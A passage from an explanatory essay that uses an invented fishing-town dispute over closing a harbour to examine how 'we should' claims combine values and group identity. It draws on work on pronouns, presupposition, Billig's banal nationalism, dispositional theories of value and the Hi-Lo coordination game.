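# Values and group identity in claims about what "we" should do

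## What people value and which group they count as theirs

A claim that "we should do X" combines a judgement about what matters with an assumption about who belongs to "we". Speakers usually argue for the judgement and leave the assumption unstated. This makes it easy to assume that people who want the same thing form one group, or that members of one group must all want the same thing. Philosophers, linguists, economists and psychologists have all studied parts of this problem, which arises wherever people make decisions together, from households to treaty negotiations.

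A fishing town holds a public meeting about the herring in its bay, which have been declining for years. Ruth, a retired schoolteacher, stands up and says, "We should close the harbour." She means a two-year ban on fishing boats, so that the herring can recover. Some people agree, some disagree, and a few are not sure whether her "we" includes them.

Two people object. Tom, who skippers one of the town's boats, thinks more herring is not worth two winters without wages. Aino, who lives in a village across the bay and lands her catch in the town, would gladly give up two seasons for the herring, but she doesn't see what entitles Ruth to decide this for her. Ruth can answer Tom by arguing about what matters more, but no argument about herring will answer Aino, who wants to know whom Ruth means by "we".

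### Values, membership and group identity

A person's values are the things they think matter and would weigh in deciding what to do. Their priorities are how they rank those values by importance. Ruth and Tom both care about the herring and steady work, but they rank them differently. People with the same priorities can still disagree about facts. If Tom thought the ban would fail because boats from further up the coast would take the fish anyway, he could rank everything as Ruth does and still vote no.

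In the sense that matters for a "we should" claim, people share a value if they would rank the possible outcomes in the same order. Two skippers who each want the last berth in the harbour don't share a value in this sense. They quarrel because they want the same berth, and each ranks the outcome where they get it first.

Membership is belonging to a group by the group's own criterion, such as citizenship or species, whether or not one cares about it. The town's criterion is its electoral roll. Group identity, which psychologists also call identification, is counting oneself as part of a group, so that one thinks of it as "we". Either can occur without the other. The owner of a summer house put his name on the roll to get the residents' mooring discount and would never say "we" about the town. An old net-maker moved inland to live with her daughter, came off the roll, and still says "we had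 a bad winter" when the catch is poor. Knowing that one is a member is not enough for group identity, since the summer-house owner knows he is on the roll.

Values and groups then combine in four ways. With Ruth as the fixed point and the roll as the test of membership, the town supplies a case of each:

| | On the town's roll | Not on the roll |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the herring first, like Ruth | Karl, her neighbour | Aino, from across the bay |
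| Puts something else first | Tom, the skipper | A buyer for a foreign cannery |

Karl shares Ruth's values and belongs to her group, and "we should close the harbour" raises no difficulty for him. Aino shares Ruth's values but belongs to a different group. If she wanted to support the ban, she would more naturally say "you should close it", and her support would not give her a vote. Tom has different values but belongs to Ruth's group, so he keeps his vote even though he dissents, although someone at such a meeting will probably say that he is not really one of us. The cannery's buyer wants next year's supply and has no stake in the town, so he shares neither values nor group with Ruth, but he can still make a deal with her.

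The table sorts people by the roll. Sorting them by group identity would put the net-maker in and the summer-house owner out, so anyone who says that two people are "in the same group" should say in which sense. Everyone also belongs to many groups. Ruth and Aino are citizens of one country, so if Ruth had been talking about national fishing policy, they would have been in the same column. Values and identity also influence each other, since people move to places whose ways they like and grow fonder of those ways after they arrive, but a person can still have either without the other.

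### What "we" tells the listener

*Character study* (Roberts 2020) sets out the standard account of words like "I", which comes from the philosopher David Kaplan. Each such word has a rule that determines what it refers to in a given situation, and "I" refers to whoever is speaking. The rule for "we" includes the speaker, but who else is included depends on the situation. When Ruth says "we", she might mean her conservation club, the people in the hall, everyone on the roll, everyone who lives around the bay, or everyone who cares about herring. She belongs to all of these groups, and "we" fits each of them equally well.

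Many languages make speakers specify whether "we" includes the listener. In *Inclusive/Exclusive Distinction in Independent Pronouns*, Cysouw compared 200 languages and found 63 with one pronoun for "we, including you" (inclusive) and another for "we, but not you" (exclusive). English belongs to the largest class, the 120 languages that use a single "we" for both, and no European language makes the distinction. Domingo de Santo Tomás, a Dominican friar, first described it in a grammar of Quechua published in 1560.

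Mandarin has an inclusive pronoun, *zámen*, and an exclusive one, *wǒmen*. If Ruth were speaking Mandarin and said *zámen*, she would be proposing something to her listeners, whereas with *wǒmen*, in the sense Cysouw describes, she would be telling them what she and some others ought to do, and the listeners would not have to act. Aino hears the English "we" and has to guess which one Ruth means. Even with *zámen*, Aino would not know exactly who is in the group, because the word includes the speaker and the listener but may or may not include other people.

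### Presupposition and silent acceptance

A presupposition is something that people take for granted, rather than assert, when they use a sentence. Denying the sentence doesn't remove it, so the usual test is to deny the sentence and see what still follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example "It's the knave that stole the tarts." The denial, "It's not the knave that stole the tarts," still seems to imply that there is a knave and that somebody stole the tarts. The entry recommends trying questions and conditionals as well, because some inferences survive denial but hardly any other change to the sentence.

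Ruth's sentence can go through the same tests. Tom says, "We should not close the harbour." The chair asks, "Should we close it?" Karl says, "If we should close it, the council had better act before spring." Tom contradicts Ruth, the chair takes no position and Karl only supposes that she is right, but all three accept her "we".

By itself, the word "we" requires only a group that includes the speaker and that listeners can identify. The group does not have to agree. Ruth can say "We should close the harbour, though half of us will hate it" without contradicting herself, whereas "It's the knave that stole the tarts, but there is no knave" contradicts itself. By that test, the impression of common values is weaker than a presupposition. It is a suggestion that the speaker can take back. The right to decide is a harder case. The meaning of "we" does not imply it, but a proposal to a meeting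 makes little sense unless the people in the room have some say in the matter, so anyone who debates the ban purely on its merits seems to grant that they do.

Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, explained how such things enter a conversation without anyone openly putting them there. If someone says something that requires a presupposition the others have not yet made, then, other things being equal and within certain limits, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, provided nobody objects. Lewis called this the rule of accommodation. (Lauri Karttunen and Robert Stalnaker had each discussed the process in 1974, without the name.) He contrasted it with baseball, where a batter may walk to first base after four bad pitches, and one who walks after three breaks the rules without changing the count. In conversation, the score tends to change so that whatever people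 say counts as correct play.

Listeners can block the change. In Lewis's example, someone responds to "Even George Lakoff could win" with, roughly, "What do you mean, *even* George?" Aino could likewise ask Ruth, "What do you mean, *we*?" She could also deny the presupposition outright by saying, "We shouldn't do anything, because there is no 'we' here. You have a pension and I have a boat." Both replies have drawbacks, so it is not surprising that people let a doubtful "we" pass. Aino would have to interrupt a discussion about herring to start one about herself, and she would draw attention to being from somewhere else. If Tom said the same, his neighbours might think he no longer wanted to be part of the town.

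According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, accommodation works only when the new information is not contentious or otherwise remarkable. Pronouns are especially hard to accommodate when the context doesn't already make clear who they refer to, because they describe so little. So Ruth can't create a group just by saying "we"; the group must already be familiar to her listeners. If she had said "we fishermen" without ever having fished, somebody would have laughed. Her listeners accept "we" as meaning the town because the meeting is in the town hall and nobody finds the town surprising. This suggests that the memberships most likely to escape discussion are the ones that already seem obvious to most people present, even if not to everyone.

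Even if nobody objects and accommodation gives Ruth her "we", her words do nothing to settle whether the town should close the harbour. In another of Lewis's examples, a master tells a slave which actions are permissible, and the boundary of the permissible moves to make the master's words true. Ruth lacks this power, though the harbourmaster has a little of it, since no boat may leave after dark once he says so.

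### The people who judge, the people who act and the people who live with it

A "we should" claim can involve three groups. The standard-setting group is the people whose values determine whether the claim is correct. The acting group is the people the speaker is telling to act. The affected group is the people whose lives the action would change. When a family decides to eat earlier, the same people make up all three groups, and no problem arises.

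Ruth's case is less clear because her "we" can refer to different people in each sentence. Suppose she goes on: "We have always cared about this bay. We should close the harbour. It will mean two hard winters, but we'll manage." The townspeople, perhaps including some who have died, are the ones who have always cared. The council would have to pass the order, and the crews would have to tie up their boats. The hard winters would fall on the crews, on whoever packs and sells the fish, and on Aino's village, which is not part of the town, while Ruth would mainly notice a change in the price of herring.

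Her reasoning, set out in steps, looks like this:

1. We care more about the herring than about two seasons' catch.
2. Closing the harbour would save the herring.
3. So we should close the harbour.

Step 1 is about the townspeople (or most of them, or the ones Ruth talks to), while step 3 is about the council and the crews. Using "we" for both makes the argument look sound, but Ruth needs the further premise that the council and the crews ought to act on what the townspeople care about. That premise is easy to defend for an elected council. It is harder to defend for Tom, who would be giving up his own income for an order of priorities he rejects, and harder still for Aino, who happens to agree with the priorities but has never had a vote in council elections. Ruth has therefore not yet argued for the ban, though this doesn't show that the ban would be wrong.

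Speakers can shift between the groups in this way without being dishonest, because in English they don't have to specify which group they mean by "we". The group that is meant to act may not even include the speaker, as when a nurse tells a patient "we should take our tablets now" and only the patient has tablets to take.

The standard-setting group is the hardest of the three to identify because people disagree about whether "should" depends on anyone's values. Someone who thinks that the herring matter regardless of what any human thinks will say that no group sets the standard. Contextualists hold that the context of use fixes which standard a value word refers to, just as it fixes which place "here" refers to. On their view, the claim may involve a group through "should" as well as through "we".

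### Each of us, all of us together, or just a good thing

Even when it is clear who "we" are, "we ought to stop fishing the bay" can mean three things. It can mean that each of us ought to stop, that the group ought to stop as a single body making one decision, or only that it would be good if the fishing stopped, with no instruction to anyone.

The "each" reading of "we" is a normal way to use the pronoun. In Roberts's example, "We're all experts on women until we marry one", the second "we" stands for each member of the group in turn, so each is an expert until that person marries. "We should check our moorings tonight" works the same way, because each owner has a mooring to check and can do it without waiting for the others.

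"We should close the harbour" cannot work like that, because no resident can close a harbour alone. A resident can only vote, petition or stay in port. The readings of the sentence can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten boats fish the bay, the herring recover only if at least eight stay in port, and each boat that stays in loses its season's income. It would be good if the boats stayed in, provided the recovery is worth the lost income. The crews together plausibly ought to keep them in, too, if they have some way of deciding it. But if the other nine boats go out regardless, Tom would lose his income by staying in and the herring would still decline, so it is at least doubtful that he ought to. His choice determines whether the herring recover only if exactly seven other boats stay in.

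So showing that it would be good if the boats stayed in does not show that Tom ought to keep his boat in, or even that anyone ought to do anything. If a storm blocked the harbour mouth for two years, all the benefits of the closure might come about without anyone having done their duty. The reading on which the crews ought to act together lies between the other two, but philosophers dispute whether people with no council or other way of deciding can have a joint duty.

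### Politicians and newspapers

In *Banal Nationalism*, the social scientist Billig (1995) argued that established nations sustain themselves less through grand patriotic display than through small, dull reminders that people barely notice. "We", "our" and "this country" are among the most frequent of these reminders. Billig also studied the use of "we" by politicians on television, who have to imagine an audience they cannot see. As long as speakers do not specify whom they mean, Billig argued, "we" can suggest "a harmony of interests and identities" between party, government, nation and world.

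President George H. W. Bush's address at the start of the Gulf War, in January 1991, is one of the main examples. In it, "we" shifts in meaning as it does in Ruth's speech, but on a larger scale. "Our sons and daughters", who were going to war, were plainly American. In "We will not fail", "we" meant the coalition. When Bush spoke of the new world order that would have a real chance "when we are successful", "we" could have meant the country, the coalition or both. Each use is normal on its own, but in sequence they put American interests and the world's interests under one pronoun without Bush having to argue that they coincide.

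Party politicians can shift between speaking for their party and speaking for the nation. John Major, opening the British Conservatives' campaign for the 1994 European elections, asked whether the party his listeners were thinking of supporting would put British interests first, and answered, "We shall." He used "we" for the party and "you" for the nation, and a moment later the party was speaking for the nation. Parties on the left do this too. Billig reports that Rodolphe Ghiglione counted statements made at meetings of PASOK, the Greek socialist party, during a general election. Nearly half were about "us", meaning either the party or the country, and another quarter were about "the people". Speeches by the French conservative Jacques Chirac showed a similar pattern.

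To find out whether the habit went beyond politicians, Billig read ten British daily newspapers from a single day, 28 June 1993, which together accounted for over 97 per cent of national newspaper sales in England and Wales. The *Sun* complained that the European Community had taken "our money", meaning the nation's money. A columnist in *Today* wrote that it was "Time we changed Government". Billig took this "we" to be the reasonable people of the nation, who stood for everyone in it, including people who never read *Today* and presumably those who liked the government. The conservative *Daily Telegraph* wrote of "our taxes" and the left-of-centre *Guardian* of "our industrial sunset", so papers that disagreed about economic policy took the same group for granted. News reports used "we" less often, but phrases such as "the Prime Minister" and "the country" still reminded readers of the nation,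 as did weather maps that showed Britain without naming it.

The survey is suggestive but thin evidence. Billig chose the date a week ahead to avoid elections and royal occasions, but the survey still covered only one day in one country, and it collected examples instead of counting how often each kind of "we" occurs. Billig called it illustrative at the time. Two decades later, in *Banal nationalism and the imagining of politics*, Billig (2017) conceded that it had considerably oversimplified matters. It blurred England with Britain and left out newspapers from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, where people dispute which nation "we" are.

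Billig also regretted the book's tendency to assume that people accept official words and signs without thinking, a concession that matters more for the idea of silent acceptance. Ten newspapers can show what journalists wrote but not whether readers accepted it, and there is evidence that people sometimes don't. Billig cites research by Manolis Pratsinakis in Greece and Gesine Wallem in Germany on immigrants from the former Soviet Union. The governments treated these people as properly Greek or German, but many existing citizens still regarded them as Russians. It seems that a state can grant membership officially but has much less control over whom its citizens count as "we".

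Professionals also notice the word, at least when the stakes are high. *Who Are We?*, a study of impartiality in BBC radio journalism, opens with guidance the BBC gave its staff during the Falklands war. It told them to avoid "our" when they meant British, because "We are not Britain, we are the BBC." Editors presumably wrote this because the mistake is easy to make.

### Questions to ask of a "we should" claim

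The BBC's remedy was to replace the pronoun with a name, and it works on Ruth's sentence as well. "The townspeople care more about the herring than about two seasons' catch, so the council should close the harbour, at some cost to the crews and to the village across the bay" is a clumsier thing to say at a meeting. But Tom can now dispute the first part and Aino can ask about the last. A few questions will get most claims into that shape:

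- Who is in "we", and by what test: a roll, or a feeling of belonging? Does it include the person listening?
- Whose values decide whether the claim is correct, and do those people really rank things that way?
- Who would have to do something, and why should they act on those values if they do not share them?
- Whose lives would change, and did any of them have a say?
- Does "should" apply to each person whatever the others do, or to all of them together, or does it mean only that the result would be good?

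## Value judgements with a hidden "we"

Suppose Ruth stops saying "we" and tells the meeting, "It would be good to close the harbour." Aino can no longer ask whom she means by "we". But on several theories of value, the sentence still involves a group, because to call something good is to say how certain people would respond to it, much as calling a joke funny says something about who would laugh. Those people are the standard-setting group, and the theories differ on who they are.

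### Lewis's five questions

David Lewis, who described the rule of accommodation, also developed an influential theory of this kind. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) held that a thing of the right category is a value exactly when we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. A disposition is a tendency that may never show itself, as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Lewis saw that the definition leaves five things open: what valuing is, what sort of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the link between value and our dispositions holds necessarily.

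Lewis defined valuing as desiring to desire. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away desires the cigarette without valuing it. Since valuing is a kind of desiring, the things that can be values are the things people can desire. Conditions are ideal when people have full imaginative acquaintance with a thing, meaning they imagine vividly and completely what it would be like. Ruth would have to imagine two winters without wages, and Tom would have to imagine a bay with no herring left in it. Hardly anyone imagines things that fully, so people can be wrong about what is good, and a whole town can be wrong together. Lewis thought a theory of value ought to allow for this.

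Lewis was uneasy about the question of necessity. If our dispositions settle what is good, it seems that cruelty would have been good had we been disposed to value it. He said that the theory does not quite imply this, but that it "comes too close for comfort".

Lewis answers the question "Who are 'we'?" with a series of smaller and smaller groups, in a passage that Marques (2019) quotes in *Hybrid Dispositionalism and the Law*. On his account, someone who calls X a value means that all mankind are disposed to value X. If that is false, they mean that everyone nowadays is, or everyone except perhaps "some peculiar people on distant islands", or at least the speaker and the listener, or at the very least the speaker. Lewis called the resulting claim conditionally relative, meaning "relative if need be, but absolute otherwise".

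Ruth could probably say "It is good to be warm in winter" on behalf of all mankind, but she could say "The herring are worth two winters' wages" only on behalf of a much smaller group. How small depends on facts about other people's psychology that she doesn't know, so she can make the claim without knowing whom it is about. Someone who says "here" usually has a better idea of how large an area they mean.

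López de Sa (2008), in *Defending "Restricted Particularism" from Jackson, Pettit & Smith*, reads Lewis's "we" more uniformly. It refers to the speaker and everyone relevantly like the speaker, meaning everyone with exactly the same dispositions on the matter in question. Aino, who would give up two seasons for the herring, therefore belongs to Ruth's "we" even though she lives across the bay, while Tom may not, even though he is on the same electoral roll as Ruth. The group also changes with the subject, since Ruth and Tom might have exactly the same dispositions about the school. It depends on Ruth's own dispositions too, so if she had grown up wanting other things, her "we" would have consisted of other people.

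### What happens if people's dispositions differ

Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, asked what such a theory should say if people would not all respond alike, even under ideal conditions. As Marques sets out the argument, Egan saw problems with both obvious answers. If "we" means everybody, there may be no values, because one person with strange enough dispositions could rule out any candidate. If "we" means only those who would respond alike, value splits into value-for-humans and value-for-Martians, or value-for-us and value-for-them. Ruth and Tom would then disagree no more than two people on the telephone, one saying "It's raining here" and the other "It isn't raining here". But Egan thought that when one person calls something a value and another denies it, they should count as disagreeing.

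Lewis's exemption for the islanders defines the group by who agrees, even though it seems to include nearly everybody. The islanders are peculiar only in that they don't value X, and that is the reason for leaving them out.

Egan's own solution was to remove "we" from the content of the belief. He used what philosophers call *de se* content, meaning content "about oneself". The belief that Bea eats the last piece of cake is about how the world is. The belief *I am eating the last piece of cake* ascribes a property to oneself, and Bea and her brother can each ascribe that property to themselves or not. On Egan's view, believing that closing the harbour is good means ascribing to oneself the property of being disposed to value the closure under ideal conditions. Ruth ascribes this property to herself and Tom does not, but they are considering the same property, so they have a common subject,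 and there can be values even if people never converge.

Egan combined this with Robert Stalnaker's account of assertion, on which a speaker proposes to add something to the common ground, which is what everyone in the conversation accepts. If Ruth's claim were added, everyone in the hall would be ascribing the disposition to themselves. Tom can't accept that, because he thinks he lacks it. On Egan's account, the purpose of talking about value is to get people "on the same page" about how they would respond, so speakers aim at a "we" with common values and don't have to assume that it already exists.

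Marques objects that two people can have different dispositions without being in conflict. If one person hates liquorice and another enjoys it, both can have what they want as long as nobody forces the first to eat any. It would be irrational for one person to ascribe both dispositions to themselves, but that doesn't mean two people can't have one each. The objection seems right. Unlike the people in the liquorice case, Ruth and Tom are in conflict because they share one harbour, which cannot be open and closed at once. If each had a private bay, they could differ about herring without conflict.

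### Harman on telling people what they ought to do

Lewis and Egan wrote about value in general. Gilbert Harman found a hidden group in a narrower class of judgements, those about what a particular person should do. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, he described a family of views on which moral judgements refer implicitly to the speaker, to some other person or group, or to a set of moral standards. He argued for his own version in his 1975 paper *Moral Relativism Defended*.

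Harman's thesis there covers what he called inner judgements, such as "You ought to stay in port" or "It was wrong of you to go out". Someone who makes such a judgement implies that the agent has reasons to comply, and these must come from the agent's own goals, desires and intentions. The speaker also endorses those reasons and supposes that the audience does too. So when Ruth tells Tom, in front of the meeting, that he ought to stay in port, she presupposes motives that she, Tom and her listeners share.

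Harman's best-known case concerns intelligent beings from outer space who have no concern for human life or happiness. They see no reason to avoid an action just because it would injure a human being. Harman thought it would be odd to say that these beings ought not to attack us, or that it would be wrong of them to do so. We would resist them and judge them to be dreadful enemies, but that would be a judgement about them rather than advice to them. He said much the same of a contented assassin who grew up in a criminal organisation and has contempt for everybody outside it. The assassin has loyalties and even a sort of honour, but they give him no reason to spare an outsider such as a bank manager.

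Harman explained the shared motives by a tacit agreement, in which each person in a group intends to keep to certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to do so as well. As evidence, he noted that most people think it much worse to harm somebody than to fail to help them. One would expect this if morality came from an agreement between people of unequal wealth and strength, since everybody gains from a rule against harm, but the rich and strong would gain little from a demanding rule of mutual aid.

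The case of the space beings is less decisive than it looks. Telling them that they ought to spare us would be pointless, because they would not care, but it could still be true. It may have sounded odd to Harman only because he imagined someone saying it directly to the invaders. Plenty of people would calmly say among themselves that the invaders ought not to be killing anyone. Harman would have to reply that these people are expressing horror in the wrong words, and ordinary usage does not obviously support that. The thesis is more convincing for Tom and the buyer from the foreign cannery. Ruth can say to Tom, "You ought to stay in, you know what this bay was like when your father fished it," and expect it to matter to him, whereas with the buyer she would do better to talk about price.

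### Ruth, Tom and the presupposition of commonality

Ruth says, "It would be good to close the harbour," and Tom replies, "No, it wouldn't." López de Sa has an explanation for why they seem to contradict each other even if "good" refers to people like the speaker.

Taken separately, the remarks are compatible. Ruth has said that people with her dispositions would value the closure under ideal conditions, and Tom has denied that people with his dispositions would value it under those conditions. López de Sa quotes a comparison by the philosopher Crispin Wright, in which two friends are deciding whether to visit one more museum. One says "I am tired" and the other says "Well, I am not". They may be about to disagree, but neither has yet denied anything the other said.

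López de Sa adds that "good" triggers a presupposition of commonality. Whoever uses the word takes for granted that the listeners are like the speaker in the relevant ways, and would be in other possible situations too. If Ruth and Tom both accept this, they are talking about the same population, which includes them both. Either that population is disposed to value the closure or it isn't, so Ruth asserts what Tom denies. They also have a reason to go on arguing, because if they really are alike, anything that would move Ruth once she had fully imagined it would move Tom too. Lewis had anticipated this answer, writing that people might keep arguing because they presuppose that "whatever relativity there is won't matter in this conversation".

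Now suppose the presupposition is false. Ruth has imagined the unpaid winters as fully as anyone could, Tom has done the same with the empty bay, and they still take different sides. In López de Sa's terms, their conversation was defective. Ruth's words fit people like her and Tom's fit people like him, so they did not contradict each other, although both thought they did. López de Sa accepts this consequence. He thinks ordinary intuitions support the claim that people contradict each other when their conversation is not defective, but not the much stronger claim that any two people do so, however different their dispositions.

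In practice Ruth and Tom could hardly ever know that they had reached this point. The test is what they would value under ideal conditions, and they may still disagree only because one of them hasn't imagined enough.

### Disagreement that survives the discovery of a difference

This account may be wrong that "good" carries a presupposition. Ruth can say, "It would be good to close the harbour, though I know you don't see these things as I do," and the sentence is acceptable. Marques has applied several tests to a related idea, that someone who calls a thing good conveys a wish for listeners to share the standard. In some of the tests, this wish seems to behave like a presupposition. For example, if Ana says that it is good to respect the sanctity of life, Bea can protest, "Hey, wait a minute! You can't expect me to respect all lives equally."

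Another test is to state outright what a sentence conveys, straight after saying the sentence. This sounds odd if the added content is a presupposition. In an example Marques uses, someone says that it was John who ate all the cookies and then adds that somebody ate them. But Ana can call respect for the sanctity of life good, and then say she hopes everyone will show it, without sounding redundant. Marques concludes that the wish is a conversational implicature, which listeners infer from the speaker's choice to say this and which the speaker can withdraw. A wish for people to become alike is weaker than an assumption that they already are, so these tests do not refute López de Sa directly. Still, "It would be good to close the harbour, and what's more, you and I care about the same things" doesn't sound redundant either, which suggests that commonality is also a conversational implicature.

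A more damaging objection concerns people who already know that they differ. Marques (2015), in *Disagreeing in context*, imagines two excellent cooks, Clarissa and Jennifer. Clarissa says cow's tongue is disgusting, and Jennifer says it is delicious. On a contextualist reading, each means "by my standards", so either can accept what the other said and the disagreement disappears, which is known as the problem of lost disagreement.

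López de Sa can say that Clarissa and Jennifer seem to disagree because they would disagree if they were alike. Marques replies with a case about the word "rich". Mary wins a million dollars in a lottery. Didi calls her rich, but Naomi, for whom a million dollars is not much, says she isn't. Once it is clear that their standards of wealth differ, they no longer seem to disagree, and Didi can accept that Mary is rich by Didi's standard but not by Naomi's. Yet Didi and Naomi would also disagree if they had the same standard. So that fact cannot explain why Clarissa and Jennifer still seem to disagree after everyone knows how they differ.

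Marques and García-Carpintero (2014), in *Disagreement about Taste*, add that people can seem to disagree without having a conversation. If two food critics who have never met separately judge the same two restaurants, and one thinks the first is better while the other thinks it is worse, readers will say that the critics disagree. Yet the critics have no common ground that could include a presupposition. The impression of disagreement might be an illusion, as when two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after one has measured them. Marques and García-Carpintero grant that this doesn't fully explain the impression.

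Other theories of value do not clearly account for disagreement any better. Some philosophers hold that the truth of a value claim depends on the standard of whoever assesses it, and expressivists treat such a claim mainly as the expression of an attitude. Both views are meant to preserve disagreement, but Dreier (2009) argues in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement* that neither does.

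Defenders of a hidden "we" have mostly replied that the remaining disagreement is about something other than who values what. Tim Sundell, whom Marques discusses, suggests that people are often disputing which standard to use. Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe developed a related idea in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Semantics*. They gave people examples of speakers who make opposing moral claims, including speakers from very different cultures. In some cases, people tended to say that the two speakers disagreed but that neither had to be incorrect. To fit these answers, Khoo and Knobe sketched an account on which a moral claim is partly a proposal about which standard the speakers should adopt in their conversation. Two proposals can conflict without either being false, as "Let's meet at six" and "Let's meet at eight" do.

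This explains how proposals can conflict, but not why anybody should care which one wins. Clarissa and Jennifer could adopt two standards and order different dishes. Marques and García-Carpintero think practical coordination is the missing element. On their account, people who presuppose commonality in matters of value are also disposed to coordinate their actions, and a difference in standards makes this harder. Two friends choosing one restaurant for dinner face this problem, but Didi and Naomi do not.

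Critics who never meet have nothing to coordinate, so Marques offers a conjecture about evolution to cover their case. Humans have faced certain coordination problems repeatedly, and as a result they may hear a conflict in opposing value judgements even when nothing practical depends on it. Eating may be one such problem. Marques and García-Carpintero cite work by Elizabeth Cashdan suggesting that children have a sensitive period for learning about food in their first two or three years, and they suggest that eating as one's group eats may have been one of the first requirements for survival. This is a reasonable guess about food, but evidence about how young children learn what to eat does little to show why people hear a conflict over justice.

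In the later paper, Marques tries to build the conflict into the meaning of the exchange. Ana wants her listeners to share her standard, and Bea has no desire to share it, so, Marques says, their desires cannot both be satisfied. But Bea can lack that desire without having the opposite one. If she is merely indifferent, Ana can get what she wants without frustrating any desire of Bea's. There is a conflict only if Bea wants to keep her own standard, or if they have to agree on one policy, say for a hospital.

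The coordination reply works best where people have something to decide together, as Ruth and Tom do. After they discover that they are not alike, they still share one harbour. The "we" that "good" was supposed to refer to has split into people like Ruth and people like Tom, but they go on arguing because they live in the same town. The town's residents are a second "we", and similar values can't be what unites them, since Ruth and Tom don't have similar values.

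### Smith's appeal to any rational agent

Michael Smith rejects any such local "we" for morality in the opening paper of *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston), the symposium at which Lewis presented his theory. Like Lewis, Smith explains value by dispositions. He holds that an action is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating according to the principles of reason. But he takes these principles to hold for any rational creature, whatever it wanted beforehand.

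Smith starts from how people argue. If one person says an action is morally worthwhile and another says it is not, we conclude at once that at least one of them is mistaken, and we ask for reasons. We are more relaxed about whether Turner was a better painter than Pollock, and are often content to put that down to taste. In morality, we keep looking for reasons as long as anybody can imagine a rational creature whom the reasons would not convince.

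His opponent is Philippa Foot, who had asked why morality should need this sort of backing. She pointed out that etiquette also tells people what they should do regardless of what they want, and nobody thinks a breach of etiquette is irrational. During the siege of Leningrad, she added, the city's defence against the German army depended only on its citizens' love for it. Reason did not require that love, but this did not seem to trouble them. Foot asked why moral people could not also be volunteers who happen to love liberty and justice and band together to defend them.

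Smith replies that if someone had asked the citizens why they loved Leningrad and not Berlin, they would have said that they grew up there, and would have felt no need to say more. They could not sensibly have disapproved of a Berliner for loving Berlin. If caring about justice were like this, we could dislike someone who cares only for himself, but we could not disapprove of him, and he would have an equal right to dislike us. Smith thinks this prospect ought to cause some panic, and that the panic shows what we take morality to be.

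He adds that it would not help to say we also dislike the people we would have been if we had never cared about justice, because those people would dislike us in return for not being selfish. Smith accepts the dismissive remark "He isn't one of us" as legitimate in matters of etiquette. People who follow its rules avoid or ignore outsiders but do not think them mistaken. Harman's treatment of the beings from space is much more hostile, but he also regards them as outsiders who are not in error.

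Smith's own view needs principles that also apply to people outside the "we". His example is a principle of limited altruism, on which relieving someone's pain, if you can, is desirable, other things being equal. He compares this with the principle that whoever has an end should desire the means to it. If both are valid, someone who sees another person in pain, could easily help, and has no desire to do so is failing to respond to a reason, just like someone who wants to get well but has no desire to take the medicine.

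As Smith himself says, the argument shows at most how people think of morality. He allows that there may be no valid principles of this kind, in which case every judgement that something is right would strictly speaking be false. He would then consider changing the concept, and he mentions as one replacement a relativistic dispositional theory, which is much closer to Lewis's. His starting point is also less secure than it was in 1989. If Khoo and Knobe are right, people do not always conclude that one party to a moral disagreement must be mistaken, and they seem least inclined to do so when the parties have little in common. Smith could answer that these people have not thought about it enough, but he would then be relying less on how people ordinarily argue.

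### Similar values or membership

Egan's dilemma depends on how "we" is defined. If "we" are the members of some group, such as human beings, people alive now, or the people in this hall, then it is an open question whether we share any values. If "we" are people with similar dispositions, then we are guaranteed to share values, because anyone whose dispositions differ is not one of us. Lewis's list starts with a group defined by membership, all mankind, and then excludes anyone who fails to value the thing in question. On López de Sa's reading, similarity alone determines who "we" are, so it is true by definition that we share values.

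Marques considers three candidates for "we": the people in the conversation, the people who share a standard, and all who are moral peers and deserve equal respect. She takes "good" to refer to those who share a standard, while the wish a speaker conveys is directed at the people in the conversation. On her theory, therefore, the first group necessarily shares values, but the people in the conversation may not. In Harman's group, each person intends to keep the principles on the understanding that the others do, so two strangers with identical desires but no such understanding would not belong to it.

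Smith's "we" looks like membership in a group, the widest one available, since it includes every rational creature. Whether it really is group membership depends on what counts as rational. If creatures can be rational without caring about anyone's pain, the visitors from space might be rational and still attack. If being rational requires caring about pain, the visitors aren't rational, and rational creatures agree about pain because the definition excludes everyone who doesn't. Lewis made this complaint in the same symposium, saying it would not help to "juggle terms" by counting a disposition to value the right things as part of rationality. Smith disagreed. He argued that unless moral requirements are requirements of reason, calling someone malignant would be much like saying that he comes from Berlin.

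Ruth's original argument began, "We care more about the herring than about two seasons' catch." If "we" means the town's registered voters, the town can vote on the claim, and she may lose. If it means people who share her dispositions, no vote could prove her wrong, but then her premise implies nothing about what Tom cares about, and he is one of those who would have to tie up a boat.

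## Why shared aims do not make a team

Suppose Ruth persuades everybody, so that the skippers, the council and the village across the bay all rank the possible outcomes as she does. Even then, their shared aims might not settle what each of them should do. Game theorists have a simple example of this, with two people and two options.

### Two boats and two fishing banks

Herring boats sometimes fish in pairs, towing one net between them. Tom and Aino have arranged to do this one morning, but they forgot to agree on which of two banks to meet at. There is thick fog, and their radios are dead. One bank, High, has twice as many fish as the other, Low. If they go to different banks, neither can use the net.

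| | Aino goes to High | Aino goes to Low |
|---|---|---|
| Tom goes to High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Tom goes to Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Tom's payoff comes first in each cell. The numbers measure how much each player wants an outcome. The two numbers in every cell are equal, so Tom and Aino rank the outcomes in the same order. Thomas Schelling introduced this kind of game, and the economist Michael Bacharach later named it Hi-Lo.

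Let p be the probability, in Tom's view, that Aino goes to High. His expected value is 2p if he goes to High and 1 − p if he goes to Low, so High is better when p is above 1/3. If he thinks p is 1/4, he can expect 0.5 at High and 0.75 at Low, so he should go to Low, even though both of them would rather meet at High.

Tom can't simply assume that Aino will go to High, because she has a reason to go there only if she expects him to, and he is in the same position. Gold and Sugden (2007) explain in *Theories of Team Agency* that this circularity remains even if both players are perfectly rational and each knows that the other is. If each expects the other at Low, each does best by going to Low. Meeting at High and meeting at Low are both Nash equilibria, which means that neither player could do better by changing course alone. High is better for both of them, but a player who considers only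 the best reply to what the other will do cannot use that fact.

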